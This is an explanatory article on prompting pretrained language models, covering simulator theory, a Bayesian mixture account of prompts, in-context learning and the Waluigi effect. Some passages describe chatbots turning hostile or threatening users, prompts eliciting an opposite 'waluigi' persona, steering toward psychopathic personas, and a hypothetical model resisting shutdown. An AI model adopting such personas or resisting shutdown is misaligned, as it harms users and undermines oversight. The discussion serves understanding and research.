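# Prompt engineering as eliciting characters and processes from a pretrained language model

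## What a prompt does to a pretrained language model

Prompt engineering is writing the input text for a language model. A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each token, usually a word or part of a word, that could come next. The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built by training such a model further. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including any instructions that the company running a product places before the user's words and usually hides.

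Most advice on prompting treats the prompt as a request to a helper. An older approach, from when people worked with models that hadn't been trained to act as assistants, treats the prompt as the opening of a document. In this approach, the writer tries to write an opening whose likely continuation contains the character or procedure they want.

### From predicting to generating

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the model as a conditional probability distribution

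$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$$

where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ are the tokens so far and $w_{n+1}$ is the next one. Pretraining fits this distribution to an enormous body of text. The sentence "The kettle is still warm" supplies several small exercises: predict "kettle" from "The", "is" from "The kettle", and so on. After each guess the training procedure adjusts the network so that the token which really came next would have had a higher probability. The model's guess then plays no further part, because the next exercise uses the true text.

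To generate text with a predictor of this kind, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose that after some prompt the model gives "rain" a probability of 0.6, "snow" 0.3 and "frogs" 0.1. The program will usually pick "rain", but one time in ten it will pick "frogs", and the model will then predict how a text with frogs in it continues. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature 1, the program uses the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to sum to one, which raises "rain" to about 0.78 and lowers "frogs" to about 0.02.

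The probability of a whole continuation $c_1 \ldots c_k$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of these single steps:

$$P(c_1 \ldots c_k \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(c_i \mid x, c_1 \ldots c_{i-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the preceding tokens, including those the model generated. The person who writes the prompt controls only $x$.

### The same request before and after post-training

A model that has only had this predictive training is a base model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was one. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", it continued with four similar instructions to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further, began its reply to the same prompt with "People went to the moon". Both samples come from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow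 instructions* (2022).

GPT-3's output is a reasonable prediction and looks like a failure only to someone expecting an answer. An instruction with no surrounding text could easily come from a list of exercises. If the same line had appeared under a username and a timestamp, a likely continuation would have been the rest of a forum thread, with replies of the quality expected on that kind of forum.

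The further training that turns a base model into an assistant is called post-training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors wrote examples of good responses to customers' prompts and ranked several model outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then adjusted GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. OpenAI said this process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompt engineering alone. It argued that the process could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That argument depends on the proportions of 2022 and becomes weaker as developers put more into post-training.

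Base models have also changed because the web text they are trained on now includes many conversations with AI assistants. *What is the base model simulation of human AI assistant*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal test with the base version of DeepSeek v3.1. Each prompt was one sentence announcing a conversation between a human and a named assistant absent from the model's training data (Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5), and the experimenter drew 50 continuations for each name at temperature 1. Many were incoherent, some turned into stories about AI or excerpts from papers, and others were ordinary question-and-answer sessions, including one on how a pendulum works. The model often began by inventing details the prompt had left open, such as a version number or, in one case, a street address in Boston and the summer of 2017. The post picks out striking cases and gives no counts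 by type, so it shows the range of outcomes but not how common each one is. Still, a current base model can clearly imitate an assistant, though a one-sentence prompt is not enough to make it do so consistently.

A longer prompt can work better than a short one. In 2021, researchers made a rudimentary assistant out of a base model by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful character before the user's request (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). The prompt made helpful replies the most probable continuation without changing the network itself.

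### The rule and what it portrays

In September 2022, a writer under the name janus published "Simulators", an essay that introduced a vocabulary for this situation. The essay compares a trained language model to the laws of physics. Those laws determine how any state of the world changes over time, whether it contains a rock or a chess player, but they don't have the player's goal of winning. In the same way, the model continues any text. The essay calls the rule for continuing text the simulator, and anything the rule portrays a simulacrum (plural simulacra), such as a person, an argument between two people, the room they are standing in, or a computer program. Simulacra that are people or agents can simply be called characters.

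The essay contrasted this idea with four older pictures of what an advanced AI might be. An agent acts to achieve a goal of its own, an oracle answers questions truthfully, a genie carries out commands, and a tool performs one specific task. A summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the first three with global warming. The agent tries to stop it, the oracle explains how it might be stopped, and the genie writes an angry letter to the coal industry when told to and then waits.

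A base model can produce text that looks like the work of an oracle, a genie, a tool or an agent, but janus argues that none of these describes the model itself. An oracle should avoid errors, but the model was trained to match text that people wrote, and people are often wrong, so predicting well sometimes means predicting errors. The model isn't a genie because it follows commands only where the surrounding text makes obedience likely, and it isn't a tool built for a particular task because it was trained only to predict text. It also doesn't act like an agent with a goal of its own, since it will portray a character with one goal and then a character with the opposite goal, or write in an obstacle that defeats both.

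The essay argues that the model is not an agent that cares about predicting well. Such an agent ought, for instance, to steer towards text that is easier to predict, or to resist being switched off in the middle of a prediction. Pretraining does not encourage such behaviour, because the model's outputs are never fed back during training and nobody scores their consequences.

That is a good argument about base models, but it does not by itself carry over to assistants. Reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI used on InstructGPT samples the model's outputs and scores them, which, according to the argument, pretraining does not do. A contributor to *Jan's shortform*, a thread of short posts, similarly complains that the simulator view is productive for base models but does not easily describe post-training. The contributor adds that it is tempting to treat post-training as a mere re-weighting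 of what was there before, because the theory would then still apply.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that pretraining taught the model to portray, and that a user of Claude mainly interacts with that character. They say they don't know how complete this account is. They describe two opposing views, one in which the network has purposes of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them, and another in which the network is more like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. The simulator view seems well founded for base models but is still a working hypothesis for deployed assistants.

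A smaller disagreement is over what the simulator includes. For janus it is the trained model, viewed as a rule. Shanahan and colleagues also include the sampling program and the user interface. They use the distinction between the simulator and its characters to explain what happens when a user provokes a chatbot into threats or abuse. In their view, this shows only that the model can support a nasty character, as one would expect after training on so much human writing, and the base model has no "true authentic voice" to reveal.

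### What a wrong answer shows

If the text a language model produces belongs to a character, so do the mistakes in it, and a wrong answer does not necessarily show that the model lacks the knowledge. Similarly, the laws of physics move the hand of a student who fails an exam, but the failure is the student's. Astral Codex Ten retells a story from janus's essay in which a user asked GPT a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. On the simulator view, the first prompt called for a continuation of a text containing the question, and most such texts do not contain an expert, so the answer improved when the second prompt added one.

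This is a single anecdote, so it is weak evidence on its own. In general, though, a correct answer shows that a model can produce it under at least one prompt, if luck and leakage from the prompt can be excluded, whereas a wrong answer shows only that the model failed under that particular prompt. Since nobody can try every prompt, janus infers that tests of a language model tend to understate what it can do. The inference is sound, but it lets a believer blame any failure on the prompt. The claim that a model has some untapped ability becomes testable only when someone produces a prompt that works.

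Some failures come from limits of the model itself. Shanahan and colleagues imagine an assistant whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, with no internet access and no way to learn the date. Asked who the champions are, it names France, the winners of 2018. They read this as the portrayal of a knowledgeable person speaking from the standpoint of 2018. The model has no record of the 2022 final, and changing the character won't supply one. But the confident tone belongs to the character, and a prompt that gave the current date might well have produced one who admitted the answer could be out of date.

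Prompt engineering here means choosing a starting text so that the model's continuation produces the character or process the writer wants. The prompt changes which continuations are probable, so the writer has to ask what sort of document would begin with it. An instruction is one possible opening, but it often works poorly with a base model.

### Characters and dynamics

A prompt elicits dynamics as well as characters. Dynamics are the way a scene, conversation or procedure develops over many steps, as each new token becomes part of the context for the next.

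Marks and colleagues use the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then starts a worked solution. A model continuing that page can write 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 8 = 2,776, then add the two numbers already on the page to get 9,716. If the page instead reads "The answer is" straight after the question, the model has to produce the whole product in the next few tokens. The character may be the same careful mathematician in both versions, but the process differs, and the second leaves no room for intermediate steps. Janus also warns that once a premature answer is on the page, the steps that follow may become a justification of it.

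Stories and conversations develop in less orderly ways. A prompt that introduces an ambitious villain can lead the model to write the villain's defeat, because villains in books tend to overreach and fall, and the model has learned that pattern. As a conversation gets longer, the opening description also makes up a smaller share of the text. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the user's words extend the character or overwrite it, sometimes unintentionally. They connect this with the Bing chatbot of February 2023, which professed love to some users and threatened others. The jilted lover and the rogue AI are stock characters, and when a conversation begins to resemble their stories, the model becomes more likely to produce their lines.

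Shanahan and colleagues add that a prompt leaves a range of possible characters open, which the conversation then narrows, rather than fixing one character from the start. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and answers questions about it, but a chatbot can play without choosing an object, as long as each reply fits the earlier ones. If a user asks for the object at the end and then regenerates that reply, they say, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits every answer, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. Similarly, two runs from the same prompt can produce different characters, so one success does not show that a prompt works reliably.

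### Where the system prompt sits

A chat window shows the user separate speech bubbles, but the model receives one continuous text. In the simplest design, which Shanahan and colleagues describe, that text opens with a preamble that introduces a dialogue and describes the chatbot. It continues with some sample dialogue in which a colon follows each speaker's name, then the user's message, and finally the chatbot's name and another colon. The model writes what comes next, and the software removes the name labels before displaying anything.

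Current assistants keep the shape and replace the improvised labels with fixed ones. OpenAI documents the layout for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, under the name "harmony". Special tokens, reserved for the purpose, mark where each message begins and ends, and a label gives the role of whoever is speaking. A first request typically runs in this order:

| Role label | What stands there |
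|---|---|
| system | The model's identity, the date its knowledge ends, today's date, and how much reasoning it should do |
| developer | The deployer's instructions and a list of any software tools the model may call |
| user | What the person typed |
| assistant | Nothing yet: the label stands open and the model's continuation fills it |

The names can confuse newcomers. Here, the developer message contains what most people call the system prompt, the text a deployer writes to shape the assistant, while the system message contains more general settings. Two of those settings, the model's knowledge cutoff and today's date, matter for the World Cup example because a model given both can portray someone who knows they may have missed recent news.

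The network receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, with the deployer's instructions and the user's question in the same stream. They differ in position and label, and in how training has taught the model to treat them. OpenAI ranks the roles so that, in a conflict, system outranks developer and developer outranks user, but the model learns to follow this ranking in training, and the software does not enforce it. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the harmony format, which suggests that post-training has tied the assistant character closely to the markers around it.

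When the assistant's message is complete, the model emits a stop token and the program halts. If the user writes again, the program sends the whole text again, with the old reply and the new message added at the end. The gpt-oss models also write their reasoning in a separate channel before they answer, but OpenAI tells developers to drop that reasoning from later turns in most cases. The main exception is when the model is in the middle of using a tool. Shanahan and colleagues had suggested that a chatbot could play twenty questions honestly by noting its object in a hidden monologue, but under the harmony rules a note kept only in the reasoning channel would be gone by the second question.

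## Theory of the prompt as evidence about the text being continued

The first lines of a document usually indicate where it came from. A page that opens with an abstract, for example, is probably a research paper. A network trained to predict text can lower its error by using such clues, because different kinds of document continue differently. Several researchers have developed this observation into a probabilistic theory of prompting, in which a prompt is evidence about the source of the text and the continuation depends on which sources the evidence favours.

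### The mixture formula

Let $z$ stand for a possible source of a text. A source can be a person, a type of person, a genre, a website or a computer program. The probability of what comes next is then

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_z P(\text{next} \mid z, \text{prompt}) \, P(z \mid \text{prompt})$$

The first factor describes how source $z$ would continue the prompt. The second is the weight of that source, meaning how probable it is that $z$ produced the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the weight:

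$$P(z \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid z) \, P(z)$$

Here $P(z)$ is the prior probability of the source $z$, and $P(\text{prompt} \mid z)$ is the probability that this source would write the prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that all text comes from two sources. Careless writers produce 90% of it and answer questions correctly with probability 0.3. Experts produce the other 10% and answer correctly with probability 0.9. A bare question therefore gets a right answer with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. Suppose the prompt writer then adds a cue, perhaps a line of technical notation, which a careless writer would produce with probability 0.01 and an expert with probability 0.20. The probability that the text comes from an expert rises to 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.009), or about 0.69, and the chance of a right answer rises to 0.71. The cue contains no information about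 the answer, so it helps only by making an expert source more likely.

Generated text joins the prompt, so the weights go on moving after the model starts to write:

| Text so far | Weight of careless source | Weight of expert | Chance that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| With the cue | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Cue, then one right answer | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
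| Cue, then one wrong answer | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The last row shows how an error can shift the output from one character to another. Even with the cue, the program draws a wrong answer 29% of the time. A wrong answer is seven times as likely from the careless source as from the expert, so a single one raises the probability of the careless source from 0.31 to 0.76, and more errors will probably follow. A right answer is only three times as likely from the expert as from the careless source, so it takes two to offset one wrong answer. This suggests that a user who gets a bad reply should delete it and sample again, since arguing with it leaves the error in the text as evidence for the careless source.

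### Tasks and authors as hidden causes

A few-shot prompt shows the model some solved examples before the case to be solved. Models often pick up the task from these examples with no change to the network, an ability called in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) derives this ability from the mixture formula. One of the paper's prompts reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish".

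In this theory, each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its text moves from one kind of information to the next. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the later sentences of a biography, the model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones, and it can infer a prompt's concept in the same way. After $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one changes by a factor of $\exp(n \cdot r_n)$, where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If each example is half as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples cut the wrong concept's relative weight about a thousandfold.

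Prompts are unlike ordinary documents, which poses a problem for this theory. In a biography, "German" is followed by an occupation and almost never by "Mahatma Gandhi", so a list of unrelated examples is improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still infers the right concept, given enough examples, if each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples take away. Longer examples help because they carry more information. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept was among those in training.

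They also trained small networks on artificial text with this structure. The networks learned in context, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts. The order of the examples mattered, and in some settings a prompt with no examples beat a prompt with a few, as researchers had already seen in GPT-3. Larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, which a theory about the training distribution alone cannot explain.

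Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applies similar reasoning to authors. He imagined an encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, including the propositions that contradict each other. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 such ten-proposition articles and trained a small network to predict them.

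Although the encyclopedia contradicts itself, most of the articles the network generated were internally consistent. Of these articles, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, the network generated propositions of that type 89% of the time. So the network had inferred something like an author without being trained on author labels, and this inferred author influenced the text it generated.

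Real text is much messier, and Andreas says real models infer authors less cleanly. His examples from a version of GPT-3 show both success and failure. In one prompt, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If Pat is described as a physicist, Pat predicts they will fall at the same rate; if Pat has never seen the demonstration, Pat expects the ball to land first, and the narrator corrects the mistake. But the same model also wrote of someone who "never ate grilled cheese" before their mother's death and whose mother always made it for them in childhood, a contradiction no coherent author would write.

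Andreas concludes that beliefs belong to the authors a model imitates and that there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold any. Shanahan and colleagues reach a similar view through the idea of role play. They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who discovers the part while playing it, and they call the set of characters that still fit the conversation a "superposition". Here the term, borrowed from quantum physics, means only a probability distribution over characters, the weight $P(z \mid \text{prompt})$ in the formula.

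The two accounts differ in what they claim about the network. Andreas claims that some models represent features of the author internally and that these representations affect the output, which an experiment could refute. Shanahan and colleagues want a vocabulary for describing behaviour and take no position on whether characters exist inside the network. In a footnote to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that the role-play framing lets people use human terms for chatbots "with a degree of impunity". The framing offers only limited reassurance, however, because, as Shanahan and colleagues concede, the difference between a chatbot acting for itself and role-playing a character who does starts to matter less once the chatbot can send emails.

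### How well the Bayesian account fits real models

The theory predicts how the probability of a character should change as a prompt includes more examples of that character's behaviour. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the character by one factor per example, so the logarithm of the odds should rise in a straight line with the number of examples. The probability should therefore follow an S-shaped curve, staying low at first, then rising steeply and levelling off.

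In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) looked for this curve in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from Meta. They used five personas that such models normally avoid, including a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant was asked whether it would say a given statement and gave the persona's answer. They measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as the persona would.

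They also pushed the model towards or away from each persona by activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the network's internal activations. Their full model of the log-odds on the persona is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of the steering, and $b$ is the starting log-odds. The parameters $\gamma$ and $a$ set how much the examples and the steering count. The exponent is a departure from the textbook case. If $\alpha$ were 0, every example would add the same amount, but earlier work had found that later examples count for less. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, to take a round number, 100 examples would have the effect of 10 at full strength.

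The formula's predicted probabilities correlated with the actual ones at 0.98 on held-out data, and its predictions of how many examples would make the persona more likely than not correlated with the actual numbers at 0.97. But the held-out data came from other steering strengths on the same personas, so the test shows that the curve interpolates well and leaves open whether anyone could predict the curve for a new persona. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts, and it allows only two possibilities, the persona and everything else. A network could produce such a curve without calculating anything that resembles a posterior probability.

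There is evidence that language models don't strictly follow the Bayesian account. If a Bayesian predictor samples its own data and then updates on them, its expected prediction afterwards equals its original prediction, at least where the order of the data carries no information. This is called the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert opinion for statistical models, cites work from the same year which found that language models violate it. The Bayesian account seems to predict the direction of a prompt's effect correctly, and often the shape, but it's an approximation. That matters for any argument that applies the formula repeatedly over a long conversation.

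### Why good prompts are hard to find

A phrase in a prompt shifts weight between wanted and unwanted sources only if one group is more likely than the other to write it. "Please answer correctly" might appear above an expert's reply, but it might equally come from a school worksheet or a forum user who has already had three wrong answers. Many sources could have written any prompt of ordinary length. Nardo (2023), in the LessWrong essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, concludes that prompting works by exclusion, so the prompt writer has to produce text that would be implausible coming from any source that won't do the task.

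The writer must also solve an inverse problem, working backwards from the kind of continuation they want to a prompt that makes it probable. They cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of twenty tokens.

Copying the openings of documents that contain good answers doesn't solve the problem either. In the worked example before the cue is added, the careless source supplies three quarters of all right answers (0.27 out of 0.36) because it writes so much more. Someone who collected right answers and imitated the text that came before them would mostly be imitating careless writers. The prompt writer needs an opening that makes a right answer likely, which may be different from the openings that right answers most often follow. The weight on each source also depends on the network and its training text, so a cue that works on one model may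 do little on another.

A prompt can add evidence that an answer will be correct by praising the character who gives it. Nardo calls this flattery and thinks it usually helps, because in ordinary text a character described as smart and honest is more likely to reply correctly. It stops helping when the praise becomes absurd. Nardo's example is Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000 and a computer of unlimited power. That description is more likely to come from a bad novel than from a truthful narrator, and geniuses in bad novels tend to make stupid mistakes.

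Adding a third source shows this. Suppose 1% of text is pulp fiction, whose genius characters answer correctly with probability 0.3, and that this 1% comes out of the careless writers' share. Suppose also that a pulp novelist would write the line about Jane's IQ with probability 0.05, and the other two sources with probability 0.0001 each. After the line appears, pulp fiction has a weight of 0.83 and the expert has less than 0.02. The chance of a right answer is then 0.31, lower than the 0.36 from asking the bare question.

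Adding that the story is completely true doesn't help much, since pulp novelists write that too. Nardo borrows a slogan from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, usually translated as "there is no outside-text". A writer can normally use a preface to vouch for a story from outside it, but any assurance in a prompt is part of the text, so the model uses it as further evidence about what kind of text it is continuing.

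Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider a more serious version of the same trade-off, asking whether people could use a powerful predictive model to draw up plans for reducing the danger from AI. Getting more out of such a model means conditioning on something less likely. They argue that each step adds risk, because an accurate prediction of what some author would write can still be unsafe. For example, if a prompt calls for work that hardly any human could produce, a hostile AI may become one of the more plausible authors. They still think that conditioning on a good outcome can do substantially better than just hoping for one, as long as the model assigns a probability well below 50% to such an AI already existing.

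### The Waluigi effect

Nardo's best-known claim, the Waluigi effect, is named after the scowling counterpart of the Nintendo hero Luigi. According to the essay, training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite, and once the opposite appears, it tends to stay. In the essay's example, the prompt has a chatbot called Bob agree that croissants are terrible. A reader who found that dialogue on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants and will join a rebellion by the end.

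Nardo gives three reasons for expecting the opposite character, and describes them as one explanation put in different ways. First, rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum notice that forbids talk of pink elephants is evidence that someone has been talking about them. Second, describing a character's traits takes much more information than flipping them from positive to negative, so a prompt that specifies a polite character already contains most of the information needed to specify the rude one. Third, stories with a hero usually have a villain who is the hero's opposite.

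All of this is reasonable as a claim about weights. A prompt that emphasizes a virtue can raise the weight of stories about its opposite. How much depends on the training text, and the effect need not be general. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, another LessWrong post, argues that if a trait is simple and both it and its opposite are already common in the data, prompting for the trait won't make the opposite easier to elicit. Polite and rude people are both common in text, for example, so a prompt can elicit one without first invoking the other.

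Playing a convincing villain also seems to take more than reversing a good character's traits. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well language models play villains in fiction. In a scene between two manipulative characters, a judge marked down Claude Opus 4.1 for snarling and shoving where the characters called for composure, and for having one of them give away the location of a key. GLM-4.6, which ranked first on the paper's leaderboard, wrote the same scene as a tense battle of wits. The paper concludes that general ability does not guarantee a convincing villain. This counts against the idea that the opposite of a well-trained character is always easy to elicit. However, Nardo's claim requires only that a model be rude to a user, which is easier than writing a subtle villain.

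The claim that the opposite character is hard to leave depends on the waluigi's ability to pretend to be a luigi. Polite behaviour fits both characters, so no line of text can rule out the waluigi. But a luigi would never openly rebel, so one line of open rebellion rules it out for good. Nardo conjectures that waluigis are attractors, and that any conversation will end up with one if it goes on long enough.

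Under exact Bayesian sampling this conclusion does not follow. If the next text really comes from the mixture, then the expected weight of any source after that text is

$$\sum_{\text{next}} P(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) \, \frac{P(\text{next} \mid z, \text{prompt}) \, P(z \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt})} = P(z \mid \text{prompt})$$

because the probabilities of source $z$'s possible continuations sum to one. In the example of the careless writer and the expert, a right answer comes up with probability 0.71 and raises the expert to 0.87, and a wrong one comes up with probability 0.29 and lowers the expert to 0.24. The average is 0.69, exactly where it began. Individual conversations drift, sometimes a long way, but they don't drift in one direction on average.

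Nardo's own case works out the same way. Suppose the waluigi starts with a weight of 0.10 and misbehaves in one reply out of five, while the luigi never misbehaves. A single polite reply lowers the waluigi's weight only to about 0.08, but ten in a row lower it to about 0.01. The chance of any misbehaviour, however long the conversation lasts, is 0.10. The argument goes wrong by treating polite replies as no evidence for the luigi, when they are weak evidence. A waluigi that was always polite would leave no such evidence, but it would also never cause a collapse.

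So collapse is inevitable only under some further assumption, and a few are plausible. One is that the model has limited memory. If it takes account of only the last ten replies, the waluigi's weight can never fall below about 0.01, and the waluigi has roughly a 1 in 400 chance of appearing in every later reply. If it then misbehaves constantly, the last ten replies will keep supplying evidence for it. Another is pressure from the user, whose words do not come from the model's mixture. If each hostile message is twice as likely in a conversation with a waluigi, ten of them raise its weight from 0.10 to over 0.99. General error in the model's updating could make collapse more or less likely, and the reported violations of the martingale property make some error likely.

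Sampling settings may also work against collapse. Low temperatures favour whichever character already has the most weight. In the worked example, if the whole answer is one token, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of a right answer from 0.71 to 0.86, which raises the expert's expected weight from 0.69 to 0.78.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version of the Waluigi effect, but they combine characters in a different way. In a mixture, one source wrote the text and the model is uncertain which. Lee and colleagues use logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the characters' probabilities together after raising each to a power:

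$$P(o) \propto \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Every character then affects the probability of every token, and one that assigns a token almost no probability can nearly rule it out. This is somewhat realistic, because the last layer of a language model adds up scores before turning them into probabilities, and adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities. For small changes, the framework implies that eliciting a benevolent persona induces an antagonistic counterpart, and that bringing out the counterpart and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than strengthening the good persona alone. The framework describes the model at only a single step, so it supports the claim that a waluigi appears but provides little evidence about whether a conversation drifts towards one.

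Nardo's evidence for drift came from a list of examples of the Bing chatbot behaving badly. In a number of these published conversations, Bing turned rude and was never seen to turn polite again. Someone compiling such a list has little reason to include a conversation in which Bing recovered, so the list can't show how often recovery happens.

### Objections to the frame

One objection is that this account merely restates next-token prediction. A probability distribution can be written as a mixture in infinitely many ways. At one extreme, the model itself is the only source, and the formula reduces to the statement that the model predicts what it predicts. If a theorist can add a new source after every surprising output, no output could count against the account.

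The frame becomes testable once someone specifies the possible sources in advance and assumes that they persist through a document, because evidence in one place should then change behaviour in another. Andreas defined his author types before training the network and found them in its internal state. Bigelow and colleagues chose their personas beforehand and predicted roughly how many examples would make the model adopt each one. Neither result follows merely from the fact that a model predicts tokens. This defence is weaker for the open-ended set of characters in janus's "Simulators" essay, since nobody has listed those characters or measured how much weight the model gives each one. There the frame is useful mainly for thinking up prompts to test.

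The theory is harder to apply after post-training. In a base model, the weight given to each kind of author depends on how often that kind appears in the training text. After reinforcement learning, it also depends on what was rewarded, and there may be no author who writes as the assistant does. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training refines a character learned in pretraining. They point out that assistants often appear to express emotions, such as frustration with a difficult task, without being explicitly trained to, as one would expect if the assistant were assembled from human characters. The results of Bigelow and colleagues also support the theory, because all the models they tested had been post-trained and prompts still shifted the odds in a roughly Bayesian way.

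There is also a mathematical reply. Some training recipes reward good outputs but charge a penalty for moving away from the base model. If training reached the exact optimum of such an objective, the new model would be

$$P_{\text{new}}(c \mid x) \propto P_{\text{base}}(c \mid x) \, e^{r(c)/\beta}$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward for continuation $c$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The reward enters just as a piece of evidence would, so the result is still a mixture of the old sources with new weights. Actual training stops short of the optimum, and the reply loses its force where the penalty is small or absent.

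Even in the ideal case, the reweighting applies directly to outputs and only indirectly to their sources. If the reward multiplies the odds of a right answer by five in the earlier example of careless writers and experts, without the cue, right answers rise from 0.36 to 0.74. The expert's weight rises only from 0.10 to 0.19, because most of the rewarded answers came from careless writers who happened to be right. A model can therefore behave much better after training even though the character behind its answers has changed only a little.

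## What practitioners found by hand with base models

Most practical knowledge about prompting base models is older than the theory. In mid-2020 OpenAI began giving outsiders trial access to GPT-3, and others used the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it. Users experimented at length and posted what worked on blogs and social media. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, turned these tricks into something like a method. Their rule of thumb is to write a prompt that a human would naturally continue by doing the task. They measured the effect of their prompts on one task, translation, and illustrated most of their other ideas with single outputs.

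### Six ways to set a task

The simplest technique is to name the task. Someone who wants a recipe in metric units can paste in the original and add "The same recipe in grams and millilitres:". This line relies on the model's existing ability to convert units, since it includes no instructions for converting ounces and no example of a converted recipe. Reynolds and McDonell call text that points to an ability in this way a signifier. It can be a single word, such as "translate", or a layout that makes the task obvious.

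Some tasks have no convenient name. If an archive writes 12 May 2019 as "19/MAY/12", two or three converted dates convey the format faster than a description would. But the model may read the examples as one continuous text. If two sample sentences in a translation prompt are about a woman who has lost her keys, the model may translate the third as though she were still looking for them. Reynolds and McDonell call this semantic contamination. They suggest adding more examples, or some context that makes clear the examples are separate.

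A known figure or situation can also replace a long list of requirements. A tenant who wants to find the weak points in a letter to a landlord could ask for criticism that is thorough, hostile and legally informed, or could follow the letter with the heading "Reply from the landlord's solicitor", which implies all three. Reynolds and McDonell give the example of a user who wants simple, thorough explanations and wants to be told about mistakes. They warn that listing those demands could lead to a comic dialogue in which an exasperated expert says the user is always wrong. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities and is more likely to continue as intended.

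The fourth technique is to rule out continuations the writer doesn't want. Reynolds and McDonell show this by repairing a weak translation prompt in stages. The table applies the same stages to a new sentence, with a slash marking each line break.

| Prompt | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Translate French to English: Le train de nuit ne part plus le dimanche. | The model adds another French sentence, because the passage may not be finished |
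| Translate French to English: Le train de nuit ne part plus le dimanche. / | The model adds a second line of French, as in a passage of several lines |
| Translate this French sentence to English: Le train de nuit ne part plus le dimanche. / | More French is less likely now that the heading promises one sentence, but nothing marks where the sentence ends |
| Translate this French sentence to English: "Le train de nuit ne part plus le dimanche." / | The quotation could be part of a French dialogue that goes on |
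| Translate French to English. / French: Le train de nuit ne part plus le dimanche. / English: | Almost any sensible continuation is a translation, though the model may then start a new French line |

A program can fix the last fault by stopping at the first line break. In the mixture formula, each repair lowers the weight of sources that would have continued the text differently. The final prompt is hardly more explicit than the first about what the writer wants, but it works better because few documents with that layout continue in anything but English.

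The fifth technique is to have the model write its reasoning before its answer. Suppose Ana's train leaves at 9:40 and takes 95 minutes, while Ben's leaves at 10:05 and takes 65. If the prompt ends with "The first to arrive is", the model has to choose a name immediately. If it ends with "Ana's train arrives at", the model has to work out 11:15 first, and can then compare it with Ben's 11:10. But nobody knows in advance where the reasoning will end, so a program can't easily find the answer. Reynolds and McDonell get around this by measuring, after each new token, the probability the model assigns to the phrase "Thus, the correct answer is". When that probability peaks, they insert the phrase and let the model complete the sentence.

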